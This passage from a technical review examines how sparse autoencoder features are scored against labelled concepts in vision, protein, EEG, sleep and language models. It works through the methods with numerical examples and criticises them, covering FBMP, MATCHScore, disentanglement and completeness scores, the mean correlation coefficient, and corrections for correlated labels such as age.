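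For on-off data, $z = r\sqrt{N}$, where $r$ is the correlation between firing and label and $N$ is the total number of inputs. Here $r$ is 0.011 and $\sqrt{N}$ is 316. Four times as much data would double $z$ without any change in the feature. With enough data, almost every feature therefore becomes "enriched" for almost every concept it is even weakly correlated with, and an evaluator who counts enriched concepts per feature will find more entanglement in a larger dataset.

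The sample size in this example is realistic. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues cut the recordings of 3,036 people into 60-second windows, which makes about 34 per person and 100,000 in all. But the windows aren't independent, because those from one patient resemble one another and all have the same age label. If each patient has $m$ windows with a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the firing rate is about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the windows were independent. With 34 windows per patient and a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the factor is 7.6, and $z$ falls from 3.5 to 1.3. The result is then no longer significant, even before any correction for the number of features.

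The simplest fix is to compute one firing rate per patient and compare those rates between the groups. Another is to shuffle the labels among patients many times, keeping each patient's windows together, and count how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one. Either way, the evaluator should also require a minimum effect, such as an F1 clearly above the floor, before calling a feature a match. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues use enrichment as a first filter. To choose features to intervene on, they rank the enriched ones by how well each feature's decoder direction lines up with the direction of a linear classifier for the concept. That ranking doesn't measure how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present.

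### Matching a concept to several features

All the criteria so far score one feature at a time, so they undervalue a concept that the SAE has split. In the bird photographs, the two features for flying and standing birds had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.46 for "bird", but together they would reach 0.89. Klotz and colleagues propose a procedure for finding such groups, which they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It works on one concept at a time:

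1. Record for every feature whether it fires on each input. Start with an empty group, and with a "residual" that contains all the inputs labelled with the concept.
2. Pick the feature that best matches the residual.
3. Remove from the residual every input on which this feature fires.
4. Combine the feature with the group by logical OR, so that the group fires whenever any member does.
5. Compare the group with the original labels. If F1 has not risen, drop the new feature and stop. Otherwise return to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size $k$.

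Take 20 images, of which numbers 1 to 8 have the concept, and a dictionary with three features.

| Feature | Fires on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| B | 5–9 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C | 1–5 and 10 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

FBMP picks A first, which leaves images 6, 7 and 8 as the residual. Feature C now scores zero because it covers none of these. B covers all three, but it also fires on image 5, which A already covers, and on image 9, which does not contain the concept. Its F1 against the residual is therefore 0.75. Together, A and B fire on images 1 to 9, so precision is 8/9, recall is 1, and F1 rises to 0.94. The residual is then empty, so no further feature can help and the procedure stops.

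Taking the two features with the best individual scores would have given A and C, which together have an F1 of 0.71, worse than A alone. Klotz and colleagues also found that this method did poorly when choosing groups of ten features from an SAE trained on photographs of everyday objects. With a dictionary of 256 features, it scored 0.08 and FBMP scored 0.34. With 2,048 features, the scores were 0.16 and 0.40.

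Klotz and colleagues also recommend choosing features by $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature D that fires on images 1 to 12. Its F1 is 0.80, so it would be picked first under F1, the residual would be empty, and the procedure would stop at 0.80. Under $F_{0.5}$, D scores 0.71 and A scores 0.89, so FBMP picks A, then B, and again reaches 0.94. Precision matters more at the start because later features can add missing images but can't remove false positives. Using $F_{0.5}$ makes the groups larger, however. With the limit set at 20 features, half of the concepts in one test used five or fewer and a few used more than ten. Klotz and colleagues doubt that the SAE has really learned a concept that needs so many features. They settle on a limit of three, beyond which the scores hardly rise.

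The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice, so it may not find the best group. Guaranteeing the best group would be computationally infeasible for large dictionaries.

### MATCHScore, and a misprint

The overall score of a dictionary, MATCHScore, is the average F1 over all $A$ concepts:

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big),$$

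where $y_a$ is the list of labels for concept $a$, $S_a$ is the group of features matched to it, $z_l$ records where feature $l$ fires, and $\bigvee$ is logical OR. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so its MATCHScore rises even if training has taught it nothing. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running the same matching on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracting the result:

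$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}} .$$

The published equation for MATCHScore has the symbol for AND ($\bigwedge$) where the equation above has OR. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's algorithm builds the group with OR, and the accompanying test on edited images (TAPAScore) also counts a concept as active if at least one of its features fires. In the example, A AND B fires only on image 5, which gives an F1 of 0.22, so under AND, adding the second feature would have made the match much worse.

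Still, the slip points to a limit of the method. A concept can be split by cases, like flying and standing birds, or by parts, and OR is the wrong way to combine parts. Klotz and colleagues motivate FBMP with a split by parts, in which an SAE might divide "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Suppose the stripes feature fires on 20 of 100 birds, the belly feature on 50, and both on the 10 birds that have striped bellies. AND would identify those 10 exactly, while OR would fire on 60 birds, for an F1 of 0.29. FBMP would therefore keep the stripes feature alone, with an F1 of 0.67, and the concept would look only half learned although the dictionary contains everything needed to recognise it. The same problem would arise with "yellow head" and "yellow throat", which Klotz and colleagues suggest might share a feature for "yellow".

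FBMP also deliberately ignores how strongly a feature fires, because Klotz and colleagues regard a feature that means one thing when weak and another when strong as not properly disentangled. They compared FBMP with an established form of matching pursuit that uses the raw activations. On the photographs of objects, the older method did about as well as FBMP for small and medium dictionaries. On photographs of birds, the older method's adjusted score stayed near zero. MATCHScore is computed from on-off firing, which gives an advantage to a method designed around on-off firing. But FBMP also did better on the edited images with nearly every dictionary, so its advantage isn't only an artefact of the score.

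### Results on birds and objects

The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset with labels for 312 attributes such as crown colour and bill shape. The others come from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on each dataset, using activations from CLIP and DINOv2. They compared ordinary TopK SAEs with three other types. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a whole batch, so some images can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains a series of dictionaries, with the smaller ones nested inside the larger. The table shows how the adjusted score changed with dictionary size.

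| SAE type | CUB, with CLIP | COCO, with CLIP | CUB, with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512, then falls | Stable or still rising at large sizes | Peaks sharply at 512, then falls |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256, then falls | Stable or still rising at large sizes | Peaks at 256, drops at 512, partly recovers |
| TopK | Rises to 2,048, drops at 4,096 | Rises, then levels off | Rises to 2,048 |
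| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Rises, levels off near 2,048 | Rises to 4,096, the highest of the four |

No SAE type or size was best in every setting, but groups of features always scored higher than single features. The difference was especially large for DINOv2 on the bird data, where single features scored low at all dictionary sizes. Using only one-to-one matching would therefore have led to the conclusion that DINOv2 represents bird attributes much worse than it does.

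Scores were clearly higher on COCO than on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the concepts, since a giraffe and an umbrella are easier to tell apart than two shades of breast plumage. The number of concepts per image may also matter. A bird photograph in CUB has about 32 of the 312 attributes on average, and most of the SAEs could use 32 features per image. A perfect one-to-one match would therefore require every active feature to stand for a labelled attribute, leaving none for the background or the pose. But in TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features, the CUB score was best with 16 or 32 active features and fell sharply above that.

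As an upper bound, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original activations and scored its yes-or-no predictions the same way. On CUB, every SAE type scored well below the probes. They conclude that individual features recover only part of the attribute information in the activations. That seems right, but some of the gap probably comes from the matching. The probe is trained on the labels, can use the whole activation vector, and can add up evidence for "stripes" and "belly" until the total passes a threshold, which approximates the AND that FBMP lacks. A probe trained on the SAE's features instead of the original activations would help show how much information the dictionary has lost and how much is spread over features in a way that FBMP can't combine.

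The labels also cause some of the poor matches. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features responded to the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", one of the top images did show stripes but was mislabelled. Very few birds in the dataset have "purple underparts", and none of the top images for that concept showed a purple bird. In COCO, a feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. If the balls in the data mostly appear in tennis scenes, a feature for balls and a feature for tennis could both get a good F1.

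FBMP treats each concept separately, so it can match the same feature to several concepts. The Matryoshka SAE with CLIP had its best score on CUB with 256 features for 312 attributes, so some features must have been matched to two or more attributes. A high MATCHScore therefore shows that each concept has features that track it, but not whether those features also track anything else.

### InterPLM and an expert database

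Proteins are a good test case because biologists have spent decades annotating them for their own purposes. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats the chain as a sentence and each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM* (a preprint, with a later version published in *Nature Methods*), Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of one such model, ESM-2. They expanded each layer from 320 neurons to 10,240 features and compared these with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database that records annotations such as binding sites, structural motifs, and functional regions called domains.

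The features were much more specific than the annotations. One feature fires on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside the domain in the test data, but its recall was 0.011 because the label covers the whole domain. Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision by amino acid and recall by domain, so that a single correct firing in a domain counts as finding it. This raises the feature's recall to 1.0 and its F1 from about 0.02 to 1.0.

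Simon and Zou address the same problem as FBMP, but they accept each piece of a split concept as a match in its own right instead of gathering the pieces. Their rule suits a feature that detects a domain by one characteristic spot, but it makes high recall very easy to achieve for long domains. A feature that fired at random on 1% of amino acids would hit about 95% of domains that are 300 amino acids long. Only precision penalizes such a feature, and it does so strongly only when the annotation covers a small part of the protein chain.

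Simon and Zou scaled each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, tried five thresholds for counting the feature as on (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8), and kept the one with the best F1. They then split 50,000 proteins into two halves and counted a feature and a concept as a match only if their F1 was above 0.5 in both halves.

By this standard, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights produced features for particular amino acids but none that matched the biological concepts, so chance and the SAE method alone can't explain the result.

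The dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference. As shares, the figures are about 25% and 14%, though elsewhere the preprint puts the labelled share of features below 20%. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence, because splitting one concept into many features can't inflate it. Even in the best layer, about two thirds of the 433 concepts had no matching feature.

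To look beyond Swiss-Prot, Simon and Zou randomly sampled 1,200 features, some that matched a concept in the database and some that didn't. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe each feature and then predict from the description how strongly it would fire on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Many unmatched features may therefore follow regular patterns that the database doesn't list. Swiss-Prot also lacks some labels for concepts it does list. For example, one feature fires on a motif called the Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix box label. A second database, InterPro, lists the motif for the remaining protein too, so the apparent false positive was due to a missing label in Swiss-Prot.

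The F1 cut-off of 0.5 lets through some doubtful matches. Three features with similar decoder directions matched the same concept, a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to those receptors. The other two respond to barrel-shaped structures in many kinds of protein, and count as matches because a large enough share of those structures are in the receptors.

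## Scoring whether a feature carries only one concept

To score exclusivity, an evaluator must start from a feature and find all the concepts it tracks, which is the reverse of matching, where the evaluator starts from a concept and finds the features that track it. The simplest method is to classify each feature by how many concepts it matches. Graded scores measure how far one concept dominates the others within a feature. Both approaches need labels, though some recent scores try to do without them.

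### Counting separable, entangled and dead features

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues counted features in three EEG encoders, which are models that turn a recording into activation vectors.

| Encoder | Numbers per activation vector | Layers | Hours of recordings in pretraining | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 128 | 3 | 585,000 | Match brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals from the same recording |
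| LaBraM | 200 | 12 | 2,500 | Predict the frequency spectrum of hidden stretches |
| REVE | 512 | 22 | 60,000 | Reconstruct hidden stretches of the signal |

The subjects include children and adults, and 30.2% of the recordings are abnormal. The researchers fine-tuned all three encoders to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings. Abnormality is also one of their five concepts, along with age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. Fine-tuning could have given the encoders more features for abnormality, or cleaner ones, so the counts describe the fine-tuned encoders rather than the original ones.

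The audit sorts features into separable, entangled and "dead", where "dead" covers both features that never fire and features that fire but carry no information about the five concepts. The classes appear to rest on the enrichment test, and if so, they also depend on sample size. Sex was only weakly encoded in all three models (a probe's AUROC stayed below 0.7), so few features could match it strongly. That left four concepts in effect, and with fewer concepts a feature has fewer ways to count as entangled.

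The researchers trained dictionaries at seven expansion ratios, from 1 to 64, on each of the 37 layers. They then chose the layer and ratio with the largest value of

$$\text{separable} - \text{dead},$$

where each term is a share of the features. They considered only layers in which the concepts passed a separate significance test. If every feature falls into one of the three classes, the shares add up to 1, and the rule is the same as maximising

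$$2 \times \text{separable} + \text{entangled} - 1 .$$

An entangled feature therefore scores halfway between a dead feature and a separable one. A dictionary with 40% separable, 55% entangled and 5% dead features scores 0.35, and one with 60% separable, 10% entangled and 30% dead features scores 0.30. The first ranks higher under this rule, although more than half of its features are entangled. That is reasonable if the main worry is a dictionary full of useless features, but a researcher who wants separable features might prefer the second.

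The procedure selected a ratio of 8 at 15 of the 22 REVE layers, two of the three SleepFM layers and three of the 12 LaBraM layers. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues conclude that it settles on a common ratio across the encoders. The evidence for LaBraM is weak, because the procedure also selected ratios of 1 and 2 at three layers each. Dictionary size still differs between encoders at the same ratio. A ratio of 8 gives 1,024 features for SleepFM and 4,096 for REVE.

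The sweep also increases the number of active features per token as the dictionary widens. That number is eight times the expansion ratio, so it rises from 8 to 512. This keeps the active share of the dictionary constant for each encoder, but at the top of the range, 512 active features describe a SleepFM vector of only 128 numbers. If the share of entangled features changes across the sweep, this design can't show whether the wider dictionary or the larger number of active features caused the change.

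The dictionaries preserved the information about abnormality, but this doesn't show that their features are separable. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the AUROC for abnormality fell by at most 0.017 at any layer.

### Features that fire but match nothing

Putting silent and uninformative features in one class hides a difference, because only a feature that fires can track a concept missing from the list. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* separates the two. The researchers studied SleepFM-2, the successor to SleepFM, without fine-tuning it. They trained SAEs on activations from seven points in the encoder, using the same seven expansion ratios and again allowing more active features in the wider dictionaries. They used the raw activations as a baseline.

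They report the results in two tiers. The first gives the shares of *all* features that align with at least one group of concepts, that fire but align with none, and that are silent. The second divides only the features that align with a group into separable and entangled. The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion, as the following invented counts show for an encoder with 128 numbers per vector.

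| | Ratio 1 | Ratio 64 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 128 | 8,192 |
| Silent | 8 | 1,192 |
| Active but unaligned | 30 | 5,500 |
| Separable | 36 | 1,050 |
| Entangled | 54 | 450 |
| Separable, as a share of all features | 28% | 13% |
| Separable, as a share of aligned features | 40% | 70% |
| Entangled, as a share of all features | 42% | 5% |
| Entangled, as a share of aligned features | 60% | 30% |

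Depending on the denominator, a researcher could report that widening the dictionary raised the separable share from 40% to 70% or lowered it from 28% to 13%. The entangled share fell with either denominator, but the number of entangled features rose from 54 to 450. Under the rule from the EEG study, the researcher would choose the narrow dictionary, whether or not the unaligned features count as dead. To prevent misreading, an evaluator should publish all four counts so that readers can compute any share they need.

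The EEG study gives two different denominators for its feature classes. In the caption to its main chart, the classes are shares of "concept-enriched" features, but in its list of symbols they are shares of all features. The second must be right for dead features, since they can't be enriched for a concept.

SleepFM-2's concept groups include sleep stages, brief events, demographics, diseases and the severity of obstructive sleep apnoea. The severity group overlaps with brief events by definition, because doctors grade sleep apnoea largely by how often breathing stops or becomes shallow, and individual apnoeas are listed as brief events. A feature that detects apnoeas perfectly could therefore align with both groups and count as entangled. Sleep spindles raise a similar problem because they help to define the sleep stage N2. When the SleepFM-2 researchers trained linear probes for spindles,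 they used only data from N2, so that a probe could not score well just by detecting N2. Doing the same when assigning features to groups would avoid wrongly counting some features as entangled.

Those probes also show that the encoder contains most of the information the sleep features would need. They separated the five sleep stages with an AUROC of 0.94, and detected arousals, spindles, slow waves and eye movements with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.92. Demographics are harder to judge from one-second tokens, so features for them could appear unaligned even if they would match well when averaged over the night.

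Every count also depends on the threshold for a match, which the methods section for SleepFM-2 doesn't give. Suppose a feature has an F1 of 0.80 for a sleep stage and 0.45 for an age group. It is entangled at a threshold of 0.4, separable at 0.5, and unaligned at 0.9. Lowering the threshold turns some unaligned features into separable ones and some separable ones into entangled ones, so the separable share can rise or fall. Repeating the count at several thresholds shows whether a comparison between two dictionaries depends on the threshold.

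### Comparing the directions of two concepts

Another way to avoid a threshold is to compare concepts rather than features. For each concept, the SleepFM-2 researchers averaged the standardised SAE activations over the tokens with that concept and subtracted the average over a shared pool of tokens, which gives a direction in feature space. The cosine similarity between two directions is 0 if they are unrelated, close to 1 if the two concepts activate the same features, and negative if one concept's features tend to be less active when the other concept is present.

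The researchers call the size of this number entanglement strength, but it can be large even when every feature is clean. Take the 1,000 EEG patients from the co-occurrence table, of whom 500 are older, 100 have dementia and 95 are both. Suppose one feature fires on exactly the older patients and another on exactly those with dementia. After standardisation, the direction for "older" is proportional to $(1, 0.3)$ and the direction for "dementia" to $(0.9, 3)$. Their cosine similarity is

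$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 3}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2}\,\sqrt{0.9^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.55 .$$

Both features are perfectly separable, and all of the similarity comes from label correlation.

### Disentanglement and completeness

Researchers working on disentangled representations try to train networks whose individual outputs correspond to separate causes in the data. They already had graded scores before SAEs became popular, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these scores to language-model features.

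Two of the scores start from an importance matrix $M$ with one row per feature and one column per concept. The evaluator trains a classifier to predict concept $j$ from all the features, then measures how much the classifier relied on each one. Mueller and colleagues use impurity-based importance, which credits a feature with how well its splits in a decision tree sort the examples. They scale the values so that each column adds up to 1. Disentanglement then looks along a row:

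$$P_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_{k} M_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts. The sum is the negative entropy of the row, so $D_i$ is 1 if all of the feature's importance goes to one concept and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

| Importances for four concepts | Disentanglement |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.85, 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
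| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.00 |

The third feature has one dominant concept and leaks slightly into all the others, which could be classifier noise. The fourth is split equally between two concepts, a clear case of entanglement, yet its score differs from the third's by only 0.08. The second feature scores well above the third, although a leak of 0.15 into one concept is more suspicious than three leaks of 0.05. A score of 0.55 is therefore hard to interpret without the concept shares used to compute it, and evaluators should report at least the two largest shares alongside the score.

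The formula in the main text of Mueller and colleagues' paper uses the importance matrix directly, and only the appendix includes the step that scales each row to add up to 1. That step is essential because most importances are tiny in a dictionary with thousands of features. Suppose a feature has an importance of 0.001 for each of four concepts, so it is completely mixed. Its disentanglement score is 0 with the scaling and 0.98 without it.

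Scaling discards the size of the importances. A feature with an importance of 0.0001 for one concept and zero for the rest gets a perfect score, although the classifier hardly uses it. An unweighted average over a large dictionary can then mostly reflect such features. Weighting each feature's score by its share of the total importance corrects this.

Feature splitting can also hide entanglement. Suppose a feature carries two concepts equally well, but nine other features carry the first concept just as well and no other feature carries the second. Each concept's column of importances adds up to 1, so the feature's importance might be 0.1 for the first concept and 1.0 for the second. Scaling the feature's row to add up to 1 changes these to 0.09 and 0.91, which gives a disentanglement of 0.78 if there are four concepts on the list. The feature looks fairly exclusive only because nine other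 features share the first concept's importance. If every concept is split to the same degree, the distortion mostly cancels out.

The disentanglement score can also miss overlap because it depends on which features the classifier uses. If a dictionary contains a perfect feature for positive sentiment, the classifier may not use a science feature that also responds weakly to sentiment. The science feature then has no importance for sentiment and gets a disentanglement score of 1, even though it carries some information about sentiment. Scoring each feature on its own against every concept, as with F1 or correlation, would reveal the overlap.

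Completeness applies the same idea to the columns. It measures whether one feature is enough for a concept:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_{ij}\log_n M_{ij},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. It is 1 if a single feature has all the importance, and low if the concept is spread over many. The base of the logarithm makes the score depend on dictionary size. A concept spread evenly over ten features has a completeness of 0.73 in a dictionary of 5,000 features and 0.79 in one of 50,000. Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes therefore favour the larger one slightly.

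Two other scores measure whether the features contain the concepts at all. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the concept from all the features. Explicitness is high if a simple probe does as well as a complex one. Both matter for reading the importance matrix, because its columns add up to 1 even for a concept that the classifier can't predict. If informativeness is low, the importances may be noise.

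### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) needs no classifier. For each concept, the evaluator finds the feature whose activation has the strongest Pearson correlation with the label on the training data, then measures that feature's correlation on a test set. The MCC is the average of these correlations over the concepts:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_{\text{test}}\big(f_{\text{best}(j)},\, y_j\big).$$

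The formula allows the same feature to be chosen for more than one label. But when two labels are uncorrelated in the test data, the squares of a feature's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. A feature that correlates at 0.9 with past tense can correlate at no more than 0.44 with passive voice, and no feature can correlate above 0.71 with both. On such a test set, only a very high MCC is therefore evidence of exclusivity.

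The MCC also uses only the best feature for each concept, so splitting a concept across several SAE features lowers it even when each of those features carries only that concept. A low value can mean splitting, entanglement or a missing concept. Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness scores help to distinguish these cases.

### Generated sentences with adjustable correlation

Real text has no complete list of concepts, so Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news. The dataset has 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

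The main experiment makes one pair of values, positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more often in the training data. The intended correlation is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. The test sentences have no built-in correlation, so a feature that merges the two values loses accuracy there. The researchers applied this to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with four types of SAE. Two were TopK SAEs with 128 active features and the older type with an L1 penalty, known as ReLU SAEs. The other two work differently:

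- *SpADE* activates features according to how close the input is to a learned point for each one, which suits concepts that a straight boundary can't separate.
- *Sparse shift autoencoders* (SSAEs) reconstruct the difference between the activations of two sentences, on the assumption that only a few concepts change between them.

For comparison, they used supervised linear probes and public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text. The probes predicted their own concept almost perfectly and every other concept at chance. The four concepts are therefore available in the models as separate directions, which an SAE could in principle find.

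The probes had by far the highest MCC at correlations up to 0.9. The MCC of both the probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, and the probes' MCC dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. The MCC of SSAEs held steady up to 1.0, as the theory behind them predicts. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were generally the best unsupervised methods, although TopK did poorly on positive sentiment. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. The results were similar when the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, except that the public SAEs were much better at finding past tense.

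Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the right architecture, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. Their use of an average, the MCC, makes this conclusion easier to reach. They average over the values of each concept first, so science is one of four domains and positive is one of three sentiments. If the correlations for science and positive sentiment fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and nothing else changed, the MCC would fall by only 0.06. Their separate curves for these two values are a better guide.

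The highest correlation levels are also hard to interpret. According to the appendix, sentiment stays evenly distributed outside the science domain. The correlation then can't exceed 0.82, even if every science sentence is positive and however many there are. Either the researchers also removed positive sentences from the other domains, or the true correlations were lower than the stated 0.9 and 1.0. If the two labels were identical in the training data, the selection step would choose the same feature for both, and that feature's correlations with the two labels on the test set couldn't both exceed 0.71. A steady MCC for SSAEs at this level would then show that they got no worse, but not that they had separated the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

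In the importance-matrix analysis, disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but not for the models' original activations. Completeness was low. Most features therefore seemed to carry one concept, while most concepts were spread over several features. Some of the improvement over the original activations may come from sparsity itself rather than from what the SAE learned, so the comparison needs an equally sparse baseline.

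To find out how widely the concepts were spread across features, the researchers trained probes that could use only $k$ features. For most of the SAEs, performance levelled off at about ten features, which is a lot for something as simple as the tense of a generated sentence and fits badly with the common practice of picking one feature to represent a concept. Performance for the ReLU SAEs didn't level off even at 10 to 50 features, probably because these SAEs were less sparse. On a typical input, only 50–59% of their features were zero, compared with 98% for Pythia and 99% for Gemma in the TopK SAEs.

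The ten features alone cannot explain the low completeness, because a concept split evenly over ten features in a dictionary of 5,000 would still score above 0.7. The classifier used to compute the importance matrix probably spreads small amounts of importance over many features that a good probe wouldn't need. Completeness and the number of features a probe needs measure slightly different things, and the number of features is easier to interpret.

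The high disentanglement scores account for only four concepts, in short sentences built from templates. The scores are also correlational, and steering the best feature for one concept often changed several of the others.

### Scores based on classification and divergence

Averages over a dictionary don't show whether a particular feature is safe to use. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes two scores that measure monosemanticity more directly, both of which need labels. The Feature Monosemanticity Score compares how well a classifier recognises a concept before and after features are removed or added. The other score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much a feature's activations differ between concepts.

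Suppose a classifier that uses every feature in the dictionary detects abnormal EEG recordings with an accuracy of 0.90. A classifier that uses only one of these features reaches 0.88, and removing that feature from the full set lowers accuracy to 0.60. The concept is then concentrated in that feature, because the others add little to it and can't replace it. If removing the feature lowered accuracy only to 0.89, other features would have to contain much the same information.

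These differences show whether one concept depends on the feature, much as completeness does, but the same feature could be equally important for another concept, such as age. To show that the feature carries only one concept, the evaluator would have to repeat the removal for every other concept and find that little changes.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares probability distributions. For $m$ equally weighted concepts, it is

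$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} P_c\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} H(P_c),$$

where $P_c$ is the distribution of the feature's activations on inputs with concept $c$, and $H$ is the entropy. If the feature behaves the same way on every concept, the divergence is zero. It uses the whole distribution of activations, so it can detect a feature that fires equally often on two concepts but more strongly on one.

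A feature can separate concepts well without representing only one of them, so a divergence score can rank an entangled feature above an exclusive one. With four concepts that never overlap, a feature that always fires on the first and never on the others has a divergence of 0.81 bits across the four groups. A feature that always fires on the first *and* the second has a divergence of 1.00 bit, because it divides the inputs in half. Comparing the first concept with the other three combined, and giving the two sides equal weight, corrects the ranking. The exclusive feature then scores 1.00 and the entangled one 0.46.

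### Scores without labels

All these scores depend on labels, so they can only test for concepts on the list. The MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* instead measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. Features from sparser and wider SAEs scored higher, and those from Matryoshka SAEs scored highest.

Similarity is an imperfect proxy for sharing a single concept. A feature for stripes might fire on zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings. These images have little in common besides stripes, so the feature could score lower than one for a single breed of dog. Narrow features therefore tend to score higher than abstract ones. The score's developers suggest studying how specific and broad concepts interact in the learned features, and adapting the score to text.

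*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* proposes the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs neither labels nor a separate embedding model to judge similarity. Its name refers to the Tversky index, a measure of the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalty for elements that are in only one of the sets. The index equals IoU when both weights are 1 and F1 when both are ½. Because the score needs little preparation, the researchers could also measure monosemanticity throughout training, not just at the end.

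Scoring a feature without an embedding model removes one source of bias, but also an independent check. A score computed from CLIP's own activations might rate its feature for swimming pools and billiards as coherent, while an embedding model trained without captions would be more likely to separate the two kinds of picture.

Because neither score identifies the concept, an EEG feature that fires only on abnormal recordings from older patients might appear perfectly coherent even though it combines abnormality with age. Label-free scores are more useful for features that a labelled audit leaves unaligned. If one of these features is coherent, it may well represent a concept missing from the list, and an expert can examine its strongest examples to decide whether to add a label.

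## Telling correlated labels from entangled features

Dementia is more common in older people, so a feature that tracks age will also predict dementia, even if it contains no other information about the disease. An exclusivity score may then count the feature as entangled. The overlap can come from the data, the model or the SAE, and there is a separate test for each.

| Source | What happens | Test |
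|---|---|---|
| Data | The feature responds only to age, but age and the disease occur together | Hold age fixed and check whether the feature still predicts the disease |
| Model | The original activations represent age and the disease along overlapping directions | Train a probe for the disease on the original activations of age-matched people, and check whether its output still changes with age |
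| SAE | The model represents the two separately, but the SAE combines them in one feature | Keep the model and the data fixed, change the dictionary size or the number of active features, and check whether the overlap changes |

Evaluators should check the data first, because correlated labels also distort the tests of the model and the SAE. If the model itself entangles the concepts, a better SAE may not help. For example, normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the brain. A model of brain scans might represent only the shrinkage, and then its activations would have no separate directions for ageing and disease.

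### Correcting for age

Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, faced this problem in BrainIAC, a model trained on brain MRI scans. They wanted to find features related to Alzheimer's disease rather than to normal ageing, so they used a partial correlation, which measures how closely a feature follows the disease after removing the effect of age. They used Spearman correlations, which replace all values by their ranks so that only the order matters. If $r_{fd}$, $r_{fa}$ and $r_{da}$ are the correlations between feature and disease, feature and age, and disease and age, the partial correlation is

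$$\rho_{fd\cdot a} = \frac{r_{fd} - r_{fa}\,r_{da}}{\sqrt{1-r_{fa}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{da}^2}} .$$

The product $r_{fa}\,r_{da}$ is the correlation between feature and disease that age alone would produce. The denominator rescales the remainder to the variation that age doesn't explain. The table applies the formula to three invented features, with a correlation of 0.5 between disease and age.

| Feature | Correlation with disease | Correlation with age | Disease, holding age fixed | Age, holding disease fixed |
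|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age feature | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
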